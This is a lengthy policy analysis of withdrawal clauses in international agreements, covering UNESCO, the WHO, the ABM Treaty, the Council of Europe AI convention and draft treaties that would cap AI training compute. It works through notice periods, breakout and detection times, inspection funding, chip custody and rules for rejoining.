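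An effective penalty is harder to set for permanent exit than for a temporary escape. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, no authority has to enforce the penalty, because a government accepts it to protect its credibility in an agreement it still values. A government that wants to leave for good has much less reason to accept it. The 1948 terms made payment a condition of leaving the WHO, and the United States declared itself out without paying.

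### An agreement can last without achieving much

In the example, the agreement survives under the lowest fee but does not change the government's behaviour, while under the highest fee the government complies until the agreement collapses. A regime's survival is therefore separate from its effectiveness, which is how much it changes its members' behaviour compared with having no regime.

The ABM Treaty kept both superpowers from building nationwide missile defences for thirty years, assuming at least one of them would otherwise have tried. It then ended within six months of the US giving notice. The WHO has survived losing its largest contributor, but with a quarter fewer staff.

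Most research on stability measures whether organisations survive, because survival is much easier to observe. Of 561 organisations created since 1815, 218 no longer exist. But in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals are generally to blame. In an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, they argued that the danger grows when a large share of the members leaves, and may also grow when a dominant state does.

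Their 2026 summary reports that the exit of a founding member makes an organisation more likely to die, while the exit of an economically powerful state can help it survive. The second result is surprising, but it may be because the remaining members agree more easily. The United States is both a founder and an economic power at UNESCO and the WHO, so the two findings suggest opposite effects for its withdrawals from them.

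The US departure may have helped the WHO's other members conclude their pandemic agreement in May 2025, as the summary suggests, but they had been negotiating for about three years, and the United States had taken part for most of that time. Even if its absence made agreement easier, the treaty does not bind the United States, which used to be the WHO's largest funder, and the number of members that agree to a text is a poor guide to what it will achieve.

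### Why it is hard to compare exit clauses

A simple comparison of treaties with long and short notice periods cannot show whether longer notice reduces withdrawals, because governments do not choose exit clauses at random. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, argues that governments fit the terms of each agreement to the problem it has to solve.

If she is right, drafters choose long notice periods where they already expect trouble. Such treaties might lose more members than others even if the long notice helped keep members in. Treaties with and without exit clauses also cover different subjects, since human rights agreements nearly always have such a clause and security agreements often do not.

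Koremenos's sample also leaves out failed negotiations, because it contains only agreements that entered into force. A proposed treaty that failed because its exit terms were too strict, or so loose that nobody trusted it, would not appear in the data. The theory that exit clauses help governments reach agreement is plausible, but researchers cannot test it directly with a sample of successful agreements.

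The data also provide little evidence about what happens when the largest member leaves. Helfer could not tell from his records whether a few states accounted for most exits. The data on withdrawals from international organisations cover many countries, but most pay only a small share of any organisation's budget. Of the six American notices to UNESCO, the WHO and Russia, only those that led to the UNESCO exits of 1984 and 2018 fall within the scope of those data. The ABM Treaty was not an organisation, President Biden cancelled the first WHO notice, and the data end before the two notices of 2025. The six notices are also not independent observations, because the same president gave four of them.

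UNESCO is a rare case of an organisation that states left both before and after it adopted an exit clause. The three Soviet-bloc states that left before there was a clause were back within about two years, while the United States, which left afterwards, stayed away for almost 19. This is weak evidence that the clause made absences longer, because Stalin died three months after Poland announced its departure, and nothing comparable happened in Washington after 1984.

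## Exit terms in existing and proposed AI agreements

Governments have almost no experience leaving AI agreements, because few binding ones exist. The first treaty devoted to AI opened for signature in 2024, and the proposals that would restrict the most advanced systems are still drafts written by researchers.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature on 5 September 2024. Under Article 35, a party may leave "at any time" by writing to the Council's Secretary General, and it need not give a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the letter arrived. This gives a notice period of three to four months,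 shorter than the six or twelve months that are most common in other treaties.

The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, so a government could not attach its own exit terms the way the United States did when it joined the WHO.

Parties also have less reason to leave because the convention leaves them a lot of freedom. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may amend that declaration at any time. A new government could therefore loosen its policy on AI companies considerably without withdrawing.

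The United States helped to draft the convention and signed it under President Biden on the first day. Britain, Israel and the European Union signed the same day. The convention comes into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Commission, in *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), proposed that the EU ratify. American ratification looks unlikely under President Trump, who rejected global regulation of AI at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A state that has only signed can announce that it will not ratify, without using Article 35 or observing a notice period.

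The convention has no rule for former parties that want to rejoin. A state that took part in the drafting can sign and ratify, so the United States could perhaps ratify again after withdrawing. China did not take part, so it would need an invitation that every existing party supports.

### Bodies that a state can leave by staying away

Most other international work on AI is not binding. Governments issue declarations at AI summits, their AI institutes cooperate through a network, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. A state can stop taking part in these without giving written notice or waiting for a set period.

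Since President Trump returned to office, the United States has distanced itself from several of these efforts without having to give notice to anyone. In February 2025 it and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The United States had hosted the first meeting of the institutes' network in San Francisco in November 2024, but in June 2025 it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

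UNESCO's work on AI is also voluntary. Its members adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, almost three years after the second American exit, so the United States had no vote on it. A UNESCO recommendation does not bind members, so the United States took on no duty to follow this one when it rejoined in 2023 and will have none to end when it leaves again.

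The US will lose influence over later texts. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) predicts that future work like UNESCO's guidance on generative AI in schools and research, which was published in 11 languages, will draw on fewer American experts and examples.

In September 2026, UNESCO's new head, Khaled el-Enany, proposed that it become "a true moderator" of the worldwide debate on AI risks, according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). A moderator does not need every government as a member, and the United States could send observers, as it did after 1984. But the proposal came less than four months before the United States, which has the leading AI companies, was due to leave, and after Washington had accused UNESCO of pursuing a political agenda. The Trump administration seems unlikely to accept UNESCO as neutral.

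### Three proposals for binding limits

The stricter proposals would cap the computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

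Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same limit for new training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which considers superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at every mental task) a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the proposed coalition and form its first Executive Council. Members could keep running existing AI systems in monitored data centres, but could not do research that brought superintelligence closer.

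MIRI has kept promoting the plan. Its *Summary* (2026), published in May, compares the fifteen articles to the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the proposal under the same title in July and acknowledged that the political will for it does not yet exist. A related text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warns that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The exit terms in all these drafts can fairly be read as first attempts.

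In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a treaty should end but does not draft one. He assumes that China and all NATO members have agreed to limit training computation, that some other states have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips. A member's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation.

### Why they borrow the supreme-interests clause

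All three proposals let a state leave because of extraordinary events, as the ABM Treaty did. Miotti, who took principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, keeps the ABM Treaty's withdrawal terms, including six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events.

Scher and colleagues use almost the same words but leave out the statement of events. To leave, a state only has to give the coalition's technical body twelve months' notice. They do not explain the omission, which leaves other governments with less to dispute than they had when North Korea gave notice in 1993. They include an exit clause mainly because treaties of unlimited duration usually have one.

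Finke argues that a government will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because its view of AI is likely to change faster than its view of most other subjects. Without a way out, it may break the rules. He still rates the clause low on two of his four tests, because it doesn't track whether AI has become safer and the events that a departing state cites are hard to verify. He rates it well for preserving sovereignty, but disputes over past withdrawals lead him to give it a middling score for precedent.

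The supreme-interests clause fits MIRI's plan awkwardly. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it. If they are right, no government could protect its supreme interests by leaving the agreement to build it. But the clause lets the departing government judge whether its interests are at stake, and a government that wants to leave has probably stopped believing that superintelligence would endanger it.

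### Four months or twelve?

Finke recommends a notice period of four months. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, might acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start to build a data centre, and Finke wants members to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but a company had finished one frontier facility in about four months. Finke uses the shorter figure, which is also shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

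The calculation works only if a member discovers the project and gives notice on the day construction begins. If the member took six weeks to decide, the outsider's data centre would be ready six weeks before the member was free to respond. Finke acknowledges that four months may be wrong if construction times change or if members can monitor large stocks of chips in other countries.

Scher and colleagues worry more about the member that leaves. They fear that if one country withdrew to race towards superintelligence, others would follow, and they want a year to make sure that the departing country cannot join such a race.

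A rough calculation shows why they would not rely on the notice period alone. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use half that capacity.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's plan allows outside monitored sites | About 4 years | About 400 years |
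| 100,000 H100s, a large data centre | Under 6 hours | About 23 days |

A country that kept its large data centres could therefore exceed the limit on the day its withdrawal took effect. By contrast, the United States took about two years after the ABM Treaty ended to deploy its first missile interceptors. Nobody knows how long it would take to get from exceeding the limit to building superintelligence, but the other members would have little time to react once the notice period was over.

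### Leaving without the chips

Under MIRI's draft, a state that gives notice must spend the year helping the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send every large cluster of AI chips, and assets such as advanced chip-making equipment, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

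Leaving a treaty usually frees a country from its limits, as it did when the United States left the ABM Treaty. But a country that left MIRI's agreement would lose even the ordinary AI services that members may run under supervision.

A state that left would also still be exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage that country's systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Members promise not to retaliate against measured actions of this kind.

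Scher and colleagues admit that these duties go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. They cite the 2006 UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for action against a state after it leaves a treaty. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers, which do not depend on membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China could also each veto any sanctions aimed at them.

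International law allows a treaty to impose duties that continue after exit, and a departing state would have accepted these when it joined. The draft justifies the use of force in Protective Actions as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many governments think that right requires an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. The draft also does not clearly extend the promise against retaliation to former members, so a country that had left could treat a strike on a data centre as an act of war.

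The larger doubt is whether a departing state would comply. The United States has refused to pay the WHO a sum of less than $300 million, even though the United States itself wrote the condition that it pay before leaving. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to give up nearly all of its AI infrastructure if it left. The Executive Council would oversee the process, and a departing United States or China would still have a seat on it. The Council needs consensus for amendments and for surprise inspections. If it also needed consensus to approve where the chips go, the departing state could block the transfer of its own chips.

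Scher and colleagues know that penalties may fail, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They suggest some stronger devices that they left out of the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side shut down the other's chips for good.
- Manufacturers could build chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
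- Members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left.

All of these would take effect before or during a withdrawal, whereas a debt or a threat of sanctions might not. They would also give each power a means of coercion in disputes unrelated to AI.

The draft also creates a problem for smaller members, because the Executive Council alone can adopt amendments, which then bind everyone. The WHO's founders addressed a similar worry by letting members leave over an unacceptable amendment. Under the draft, a small country that wanted to leave over a new rule from the United States and China would have to claim that its supreme interests were in danger, and then surrender its chips.

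### When an agreement ends for everyone

A withdrawal clause covers a single state that wants to leave early. Finke is more interested in how an agreement should end once its purpose has been achieved. He looked at a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse.

His own plan has two stages. The limit on computation would apply for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

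A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but Finke notes that companies that expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to race. MIRI's draft has no end date, only a review conference every three years. Miotti proposes holding one at least annually.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and to the controversies over the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties. The naval treaty is an odd example, because it did have an exit provision. No government could end it before 31 December 1936, and a government that wanted to end it had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everybody on the earliest possible date. This is better evidence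 for barring exit for a long period than for leaving out an exit clause.

Leaving out an exit clause would not settle whether a state could withdraw, either. Finke suggests that a new rival outside the agreement could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention. But if negotiators had left out the clause because they saw no such rival, they would have some difficulty claiming that they had not foreseen one.

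### The terms compared

| Text | Ground for exit | Notice | Duties after notice or exit | Treatment of leavers | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | None needed | 3 to 4 months | None specific to leavers | No special rule | No special rule |
| Miotti, 2023 draft | Extraordinary events, which the state must describe | 6 months | None specified | None specified | Open to new members, so probably possible |
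| Scher and colleagues, 2025 draft | Extraordinary events, with no duty to describe them | 12 months | Remove or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Still subject to Protective Actions | None specified |
| Finke, 2026 recommendations | Extraordinary events | 4 months | None proposed | Left open | None proposed |

None of the four has specific terms for a country that leaves and later wants to rejoin, although the United States has left and rejoined UNESCO twice. The gap matters most in MIRI's draft, because a returning country might have destroyed its chips or sent them abroad and would need to know whether it could have them back.

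### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks now under way are much more modest than any of these drafts. In September 2026, during President Xi's state visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China's announcement used the term "AI". The dialogue is therefore not a negotiation about superintelligence in MIRI's sense, and any future treaty would need to define its terms carefully.

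The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The announced wording on the dialogue and the incident channel has no exit terms and hardly needs them, because either side can stop attending the meetings or answering the messages.

In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out a bilateral deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should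 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Without a published text, it is unclear which decisions are covered or how much a person must do to be "involved". Either government could secretly abandon the understanding, and the other might not find out. Satellites can show a missile silo under construction, but not whether an officer approved a target that an AI system had chosen.

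## Designing an exit clause for an AI agreement

Suppose the United States, China and several dozen other countries agree to cap the computation used to train any AI system, and set up an inspectorate to check compliance. The withdrawals from UNESCO, the WHO and the ABM Treaty are a fair guide to how governments treat deadlines, debts and vacated seats, but a poorer one to a withdrawal that could become dangerous within weeks.

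An AI inspectorate could lose funding when a member left, as UNESCO and the WHO did when the US withdrew, but the remaining members would worry far more about what the departing state might build. The ABM Treaty is a closer precedent in that respect, but a state could need far less time to exceed a limit on AI than to build a prohibited missile defense.

The table shows the range of choices open to drafters and how much experience they have to go on.

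| Choice | Loose version | Strict version | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for leaving | Any reason | Listed events only | UNESCO asked for no reason and the ABM Treaty for extraordinary events; the US left both |
| Notice period | 3 or 4 months | 48 months or more | 6 to 17 months in the American cases |
| Review of reasons | None | A panel reports before the exit date | Trade disputes, but not the ABM Treaty |
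| Money | Debts survive the exit | Members pay in advance | Debts survived at UNESCO and went unpaid at the WHO |
| Duties after exit | None | Monitoring of chips continues | Investment treaties; stalled proposals on nuclear equipment |
| Rights of the others | Bound until the exit date | Free to respond from the day of notice | Very little |
| Return | A new negotiation | A letter and an inspection | Easy returns to UNESCO and the Paris Agreement, without inspections |

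### Grounds for leaving

An exit clause that requires no reason at least spares governments from inventing one. But drafters of AI agreements have preferred the supreme-interests clause, which may help win signatures because diplomats know it well. Peacock and colleagues found that a state that had signed four environmental treaties with a given notice period had about twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed one. This finding concerns notice periods, so it only suggests that familiar grounds for withdrawal might have a similar effect.

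The clause is weak because extraordinary events are common in AI. Companies release stronger models every few months, so a government that wanted to leave would soon have something to cite. Drafters could instead list the events that count, such as a breach that inspectors have confirmed, or preparations for a training run above the limit in a country outside the agreement. But no list will be complete, and a government facing a real danger that the drafters had not foreseen would probably leave anyway, without giving notice.

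Two notice periods would meet part of this objection. A state could leave after a few months if an event listed in the agreement occurred, or after several years for any other reason. None of the American cases tests such a rule.

Finke describes a stricter exit clause in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a party at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. In an AI agreement, the same rule would bind states when they were probably most tempted to break the limit. But no state with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty, and the states with the most AI chips might be just as reluctant.

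### Notice periods and presidential terms

A US presidential term lasts 48 months. If a new president gives notice on the first day, a six-month notice period leaves the country outside the agreement for the other 42 months of the term, and a twelve-month period leaves it outside for 36. With a notice period of 48 months or more, the country spends none of the term outside and a successor can cancel the notice. (Exactly 48 months would end on inauguration day, so a careful drafter would add a few weeks.)

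Re-election weakens this protection. Under a 48-month rule, four of the six American notices to UNESCO, the WHO and Russia would have passed to another president before taking effect. But President Reagan's notice to UNESCO would have taken effect in December 1987 and President Bush's notice on the ABM Treaty in December 2005, during their own second terms.

The United States has been better at observing waiting periods for withdrawal than at paying what it owes. The first Trump administration waited out the delays in the Paris Agreement, and the second waited out the year's notice at the WHO. But Washington gave up little by waiting in either case. A government that thought a rival was about to overtake it in AI would have a much stronger reason to leave before a four-year waiting period ended.

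Investment treaties suggest another way to delay an exit until after the next election. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, examined the exit terms of 2,536 treaties that protect foreign investors. The strictest let a state leave only during a set window and renew automatically if it misses the window. An AI agreement could require twelve months' notice and let exits take effect only on the 1 July after each US presidential election. Notice given in January 2025 would then have taken effect in July 2029. But every member would face the same exit date, so each might prepare to race in case the others left. China might also question why the dates should follow American elections.

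A long notice period is also less democratic, because it could delay an exit that voters chose by electing a president who had promised to leave. The agreement could allow exit after twelve months if the national legislature approved it, and after four years if the executive acted alone. This would hold American presidents to something like Harold Koh's mirror principle. It would do little to slow China, whose legislature does not defy the country's leaders, and American negotiators would certainly notice the difference.

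### Notice, breakout and detection

A long notice period helps the other members only if the departing state keeps obeying the limit. Four quantities, all in months, show why:

- N is the notice period.
- B is the breakout time, which the leaver needs to build what the limit forbids.
- R is the time the others need to respond, either by matching the leaver or by protecting themselves.
- D is the detection lag, the time between the start of any cheating and its discovery.

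Suppose the notice period is N months, the withdrawing party needs B months to build the forbidden system, and the other parties need R months to respond. If the withdrawing party complies with the agreement during the notice period, it cannot have the system until N + B months after giving notice. The others can start responding on the day of the notice, so they are protected if N + B is at least R.

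If the leaver instead begins secretly on the day it gives notice, it finishes after B months. Others who wait for proof of cheating are ready only after D + R months, so they are protected only if B is at least D + R, however long the notice period is.

The numbers below are illustrative, and the detection lag is a guess. The breakout time for missile defence is roughly the historical one. The breakout time for AI is one month, which is about how long a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would need for a training run of 10^26 operations. The response time of nine months is based on Finke's assumption that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, plus two months for a government to decide.

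| Example | N | B | D | R | If the leaver obeys | If the leaver cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, first interceptors | 6 | 24 | 3 | 18 | 30 ≥ 18: protected | 24 ≥ 21: protected |
| AI limit, short notice | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 < 9: exposed | 1 < 12: exposed |
| AI limit, long notice | 12 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 ≥ 9: protected | 1 < 12: exposed |
| AI limit, long notice, chips always outside the leaver's control | 12 | 13 | 3 | 9 | 25 ≥ 9: protected | 13 ≥ 12: protected |

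In the last row, the leaver has to build a new data centre, which takes twelve months at the fastest planned pace Finke reports, and then train for a month. If the leaver matched the record construction time of about four months, breakout would take five months and the others would again be exposed to cheating. This estimate also depends on the chips being out of the leaver's reach from the start. A duty to surrender them during the notice period, as in MIRI's draft, does not slow a state that cheats during that period.

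The detection lag is hard to estimate. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the company that owns them. They could probably trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Hiding 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult, but inspectors could not rule it out.

Breakout time may also shrink while everyone complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a joint pause in which the country that is behind secretly resumes work. The leader keeps its lead only if detection and response together take less time than the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's example, the follower keeps adding chips that a secret programme could use, so the time it needs falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The detection and response times in the table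 add up to 12 months, so the leader would have just enough time on the first day and be more than three months short a year later.

The problem is worse between near equals. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but catch-up times would plausibly keep shrinking for as long as countries keep acquiring chips. This suggests that inspections adequate for the first year of an agreement may be too slow for the third.

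Recent AI progress is another reason not to fix these numbers for long. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That rise took less time than a twelve-month notice period. A test score does not measure danger, and a cap on training would presumably slow progress. Still, negotiators who chose a response time in March would have had good reason to revisit it by November.

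### Who checks the reasons?

Nobody had the job of examining the reasons the United States gave for leaving the ABM Treaty. An AI agreement could require a panel of technical experts to report, within, say, 60 days, on the events a state cites as its reasons for leaving. The panel could not block an exit, but the state could use the faster route only if the panel confirmed that such an event had occurred.

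The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers modest support for this. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) quote the legal scholar Mohammed Shaker, who called its requirement that states give notice and reasons for leaving "an additional brake on hasty withdrawal action" that does not limit the right to leave. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in 1993, though talks with the United States probably mattered more than the treaty's requirements.

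The best evidence may be secret. A government would hesitate to show satellite images of a rival's data centre to a panel that included the rival's experts. It might prefer the slower exit, or ignore the rules, but the prospect of a faster exit would give it some reason to share what it could. Inspectors can at least visit a data centre, whereas a claim that a rival's new model is dangerous would be much harder to settle.

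### Paying the inspectors

Inspectors must be able to keep working while a member is leaving, which is when the other members need them most. Suppose the inspectorate costs $400 million a year. If a member that pays 22% stops paying on the day it gives notice, the inspectorate loses $88 million a year. Capping each member's share at 10% would limit the loss from a single departure to $40 million a year.

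The experience of UNESCO and the WHO strongly supports spreading the dues among members, but a low ceiling on each member's share would make countries with few AI chips pay more so that inspectors could watch countries with many. Spreading the dues is also impossible if the United States and China are the only members.

Members could also pay in advance. If each deposited two years of dues on joining, the member that paid 22% would leave $176 million behind when it withdrew. The WHO's unpaid dues and depleted emergency fund suggest that the inspectorate would need to hold these deposits in cash and have a rule that members replace any money it spends from them.

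Legislatures may object to paying two years of dues to a body that has not yet inspected anything, so a fee on chips could supply part of the reserve. A $20 fee on each of the 20.2 million chips already produced would have raised about $404 million, roughly one year's budget. That fee is less than 0.1% of the price of an H100, which costs around $30,000. If manufacturers paid the fee at the time of sale, the money would not depend on an annual vote in Congress. A departing government could still order its manufacturers to stop paying, so a fee could not replace the reserve.

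### What happens to the data and the chips

By the time a state left, inspectors would know a great deal about its AI industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes cameras inside data centres, checks of building designs for hidden rooms, and records from equipment suppliers. After the exit, the other members would want to keep this information, because knowing where the chips used to be would help them find a secret programme. The departing state would want it back, because it would also help an enemy choose targets.

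If members expect the inspectorate to keep everything, they may refuse to reveal much. As a compromise, the inspectorate could keep chip counts, serial numbers and its own findings, but return or destroy floor plans and records of what each data centre was running. The departing state would have to leave the cameras on until the exit date. The American cases offer no close precedent for this division, and intelligence agencies would surely copy whatever they had seen.

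Nuclear equipment is a closer parallel to the chips themselves. In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment proposed that countries selling nuclear equipment reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It noted that suppliers were also considering a rule to keep sold items under inspection for as long as they existed. The European Union (2005) told the treaty's other members that they needed to clarify the consequences of leaving.

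According to Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, these efforts produced only a 2009 Security Council resolution that "encouraged" suppliers to recover their equipment and "urged" states to make permanent inspections a condition of sale. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states that includes Japan, was still making proposals on the subject at the treaty's tenth review conference. An AI agreement should include these duties from the start, because members may never agree to add them later.

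Supply contracts could discourage countries that import their chips from leaving the agreement, but they would have much less effect on the United States, where the leading chips are designed, or China, which now makes its own.

Some duties in investment treaties last much longer after a state leaves. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must protect existing investments for another 20 years. Investors can enforce such duties by claiming compensation, sometimes worth billions of dollars. An AI agreement would have no similar group to bring claims. Long-lasting duties also don't always discourage exit. Wu (2024) studied 473 investment treaties and found that countries that score well on measures of national performance are more likely to end a treaty when its duties last longer after an exit.

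In an AI agreement, a fixed exit date with duties that continue after it is safer than requiring a state to complete its duties before its exit takes effect. During the Paris negotiations, a group of Latin American governments called AILAC proposed that a country could leave only after meeting its current commitment on emissions, but the final agreement left this out. Such a condition might produce the same uncertainty as the WHO's payment condition, and uncertainty would be more dangerous in AI. WHO members can carry on without knowing whether the United States has left, but members of an AI agreement would need to know whether a rival was still bound by the limit.

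### What the other members may do

The calculation for an obedient leaver assumed that the others could start to respond on the day of the notice. But if they need to train larger systems to respond, the agreement may forbid that until the exit date. In that case, with twelve months' notice, a breakout time of one month and a response time of nine, the leaver would have its system after 13 months and the others would be ready after 21, leaving them eight months behind, the same as with no notice.

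The other parties therefore need some right to act early. The agreement could let them build data centres and prepare training runs from the day of the notice, and suspend the limit for themselves when the exit takes effect. If inspectors found that the leaver was already cheating, the other parties could suspend the limit at once.

One departure could set off a race, in which each government treats the others' preparations as a reason to hurry. Japan's notice in 1934 ended the Washington Naval Treaty for everybody, and Russia left the Open Skies Treaty after the United States did. Drafters could reduce this risk by letting members suspend the limit without suspending inspections. Each member would then know how far the others had gone, and the inspectorate would still exist if they wanted to restore the limit. The United States and Russia had no such arrangement in 2002, when the ABM Treaty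 and its consultative commission ended together. No one can say whether rivals would tolerate inspections once they had started to race.

If a smaller member left, the others would usually have no reason to suspend anything.

### A simple route back

The cases support an easy return more clearly than they support almost any other term. The United States could rejoin UNESCO and the Paris Agreement without the other members' approval, but it could not rejoin the ABM Treaty that way. An AI agreement could let a former member return by sending a letter and admitting inspectors, without a vote by the other members. It could also charge the returning member a modest sum for its years away, like the one the Soviet bloc paid at the WHO.

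An AI agreement would need one safeguard that UNESCO did not, because a state with a breakout time of a month could leave, train a powerful system, and return with something no other member was allowed to build. The state could promise to delete the system, but software is easy to copy, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

A state should therefore be able to rejoin by letter only if inspectors had continued to monitor its data centres and its records showed no training run above the limit. Any other state would have to negotiate its return. This rule would also give a government a reason to leave the cameras on after it withdrew.

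If a state left the agreement, storing its chips abroad would make it easier for the state to rejoin than destroying them would, because it could get the chips back. But its government would have to trust the country holding them, and may remember how often governments have frozen one another's assets.

Cancelling a notice should be simpler still, since the state has not yet left. The state should be able to cancel by letter on any day before the exit date. Any later notice would have to run for the full notice period, which would rule out the one-day exit that North Korea attempted in 2003.

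### Would strict terms keep countries out?

Peacock and colleagues come closest to testing how notice periods affect whether states sign a treaty. From 2004 to 2014, states were much more likely to sign environmental treaties that required more than twelve months' notice than those that required exactly twelve. But from 1994 to 2004, they were less likely to. Only about a dozen of the 619 treaties (roughly 2%) had such long notice periods, so a few popular or unpopular treaties could account for either result.

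Other research suggests that the answer depends on who is joining. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that exit clauses are more common in organisations where a majority can outvote a member than in those that require unanimity. They argue that weaker states insist on a way out in case the others later change the rules against them. In MIRI's draft, a small council can bind everyone to amendments, so smaller countries would have good reason to insist on an easy exit. Giving them one would carry little risk, since a country with no large data centres has a long breakout time.

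Stronger states have mixed motives. Huikuri and Shim found that democracies that invest abroad tend to accept short commitments with other democracies and demand longer ones from autocracies. Both parties to an investment treaty face the same terms, so a democracy that wants to bind its partner for longer must also bind itself. If the pattern carried over to AI, the United States would want a long notice period for China and would have to accept one for itself.

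### Can any clause hold a great power?

Critics of an agreement with China doubt that China would obey the limits, let alone the exit clause. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and that AI rules would mainly hold back the United States. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that favours talks, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making a similar point in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

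Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. If they are right, neither government should want to leave an agreement while the other complies. But a future leader could still disagree, and American policy towards UNESCO and the WHO changed with almost every recent president.

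An exit clause can give the other members warning and give a hesitant government time to change its mind, as President Biden's cancellation of the WHO withdrawal notice shows. It would not stop a great power that was determined to leave, just as the WHO could not make the United States pay. For protection against such a power, the members would have to rely on inspections, their own ability to respond, and control of the chips.

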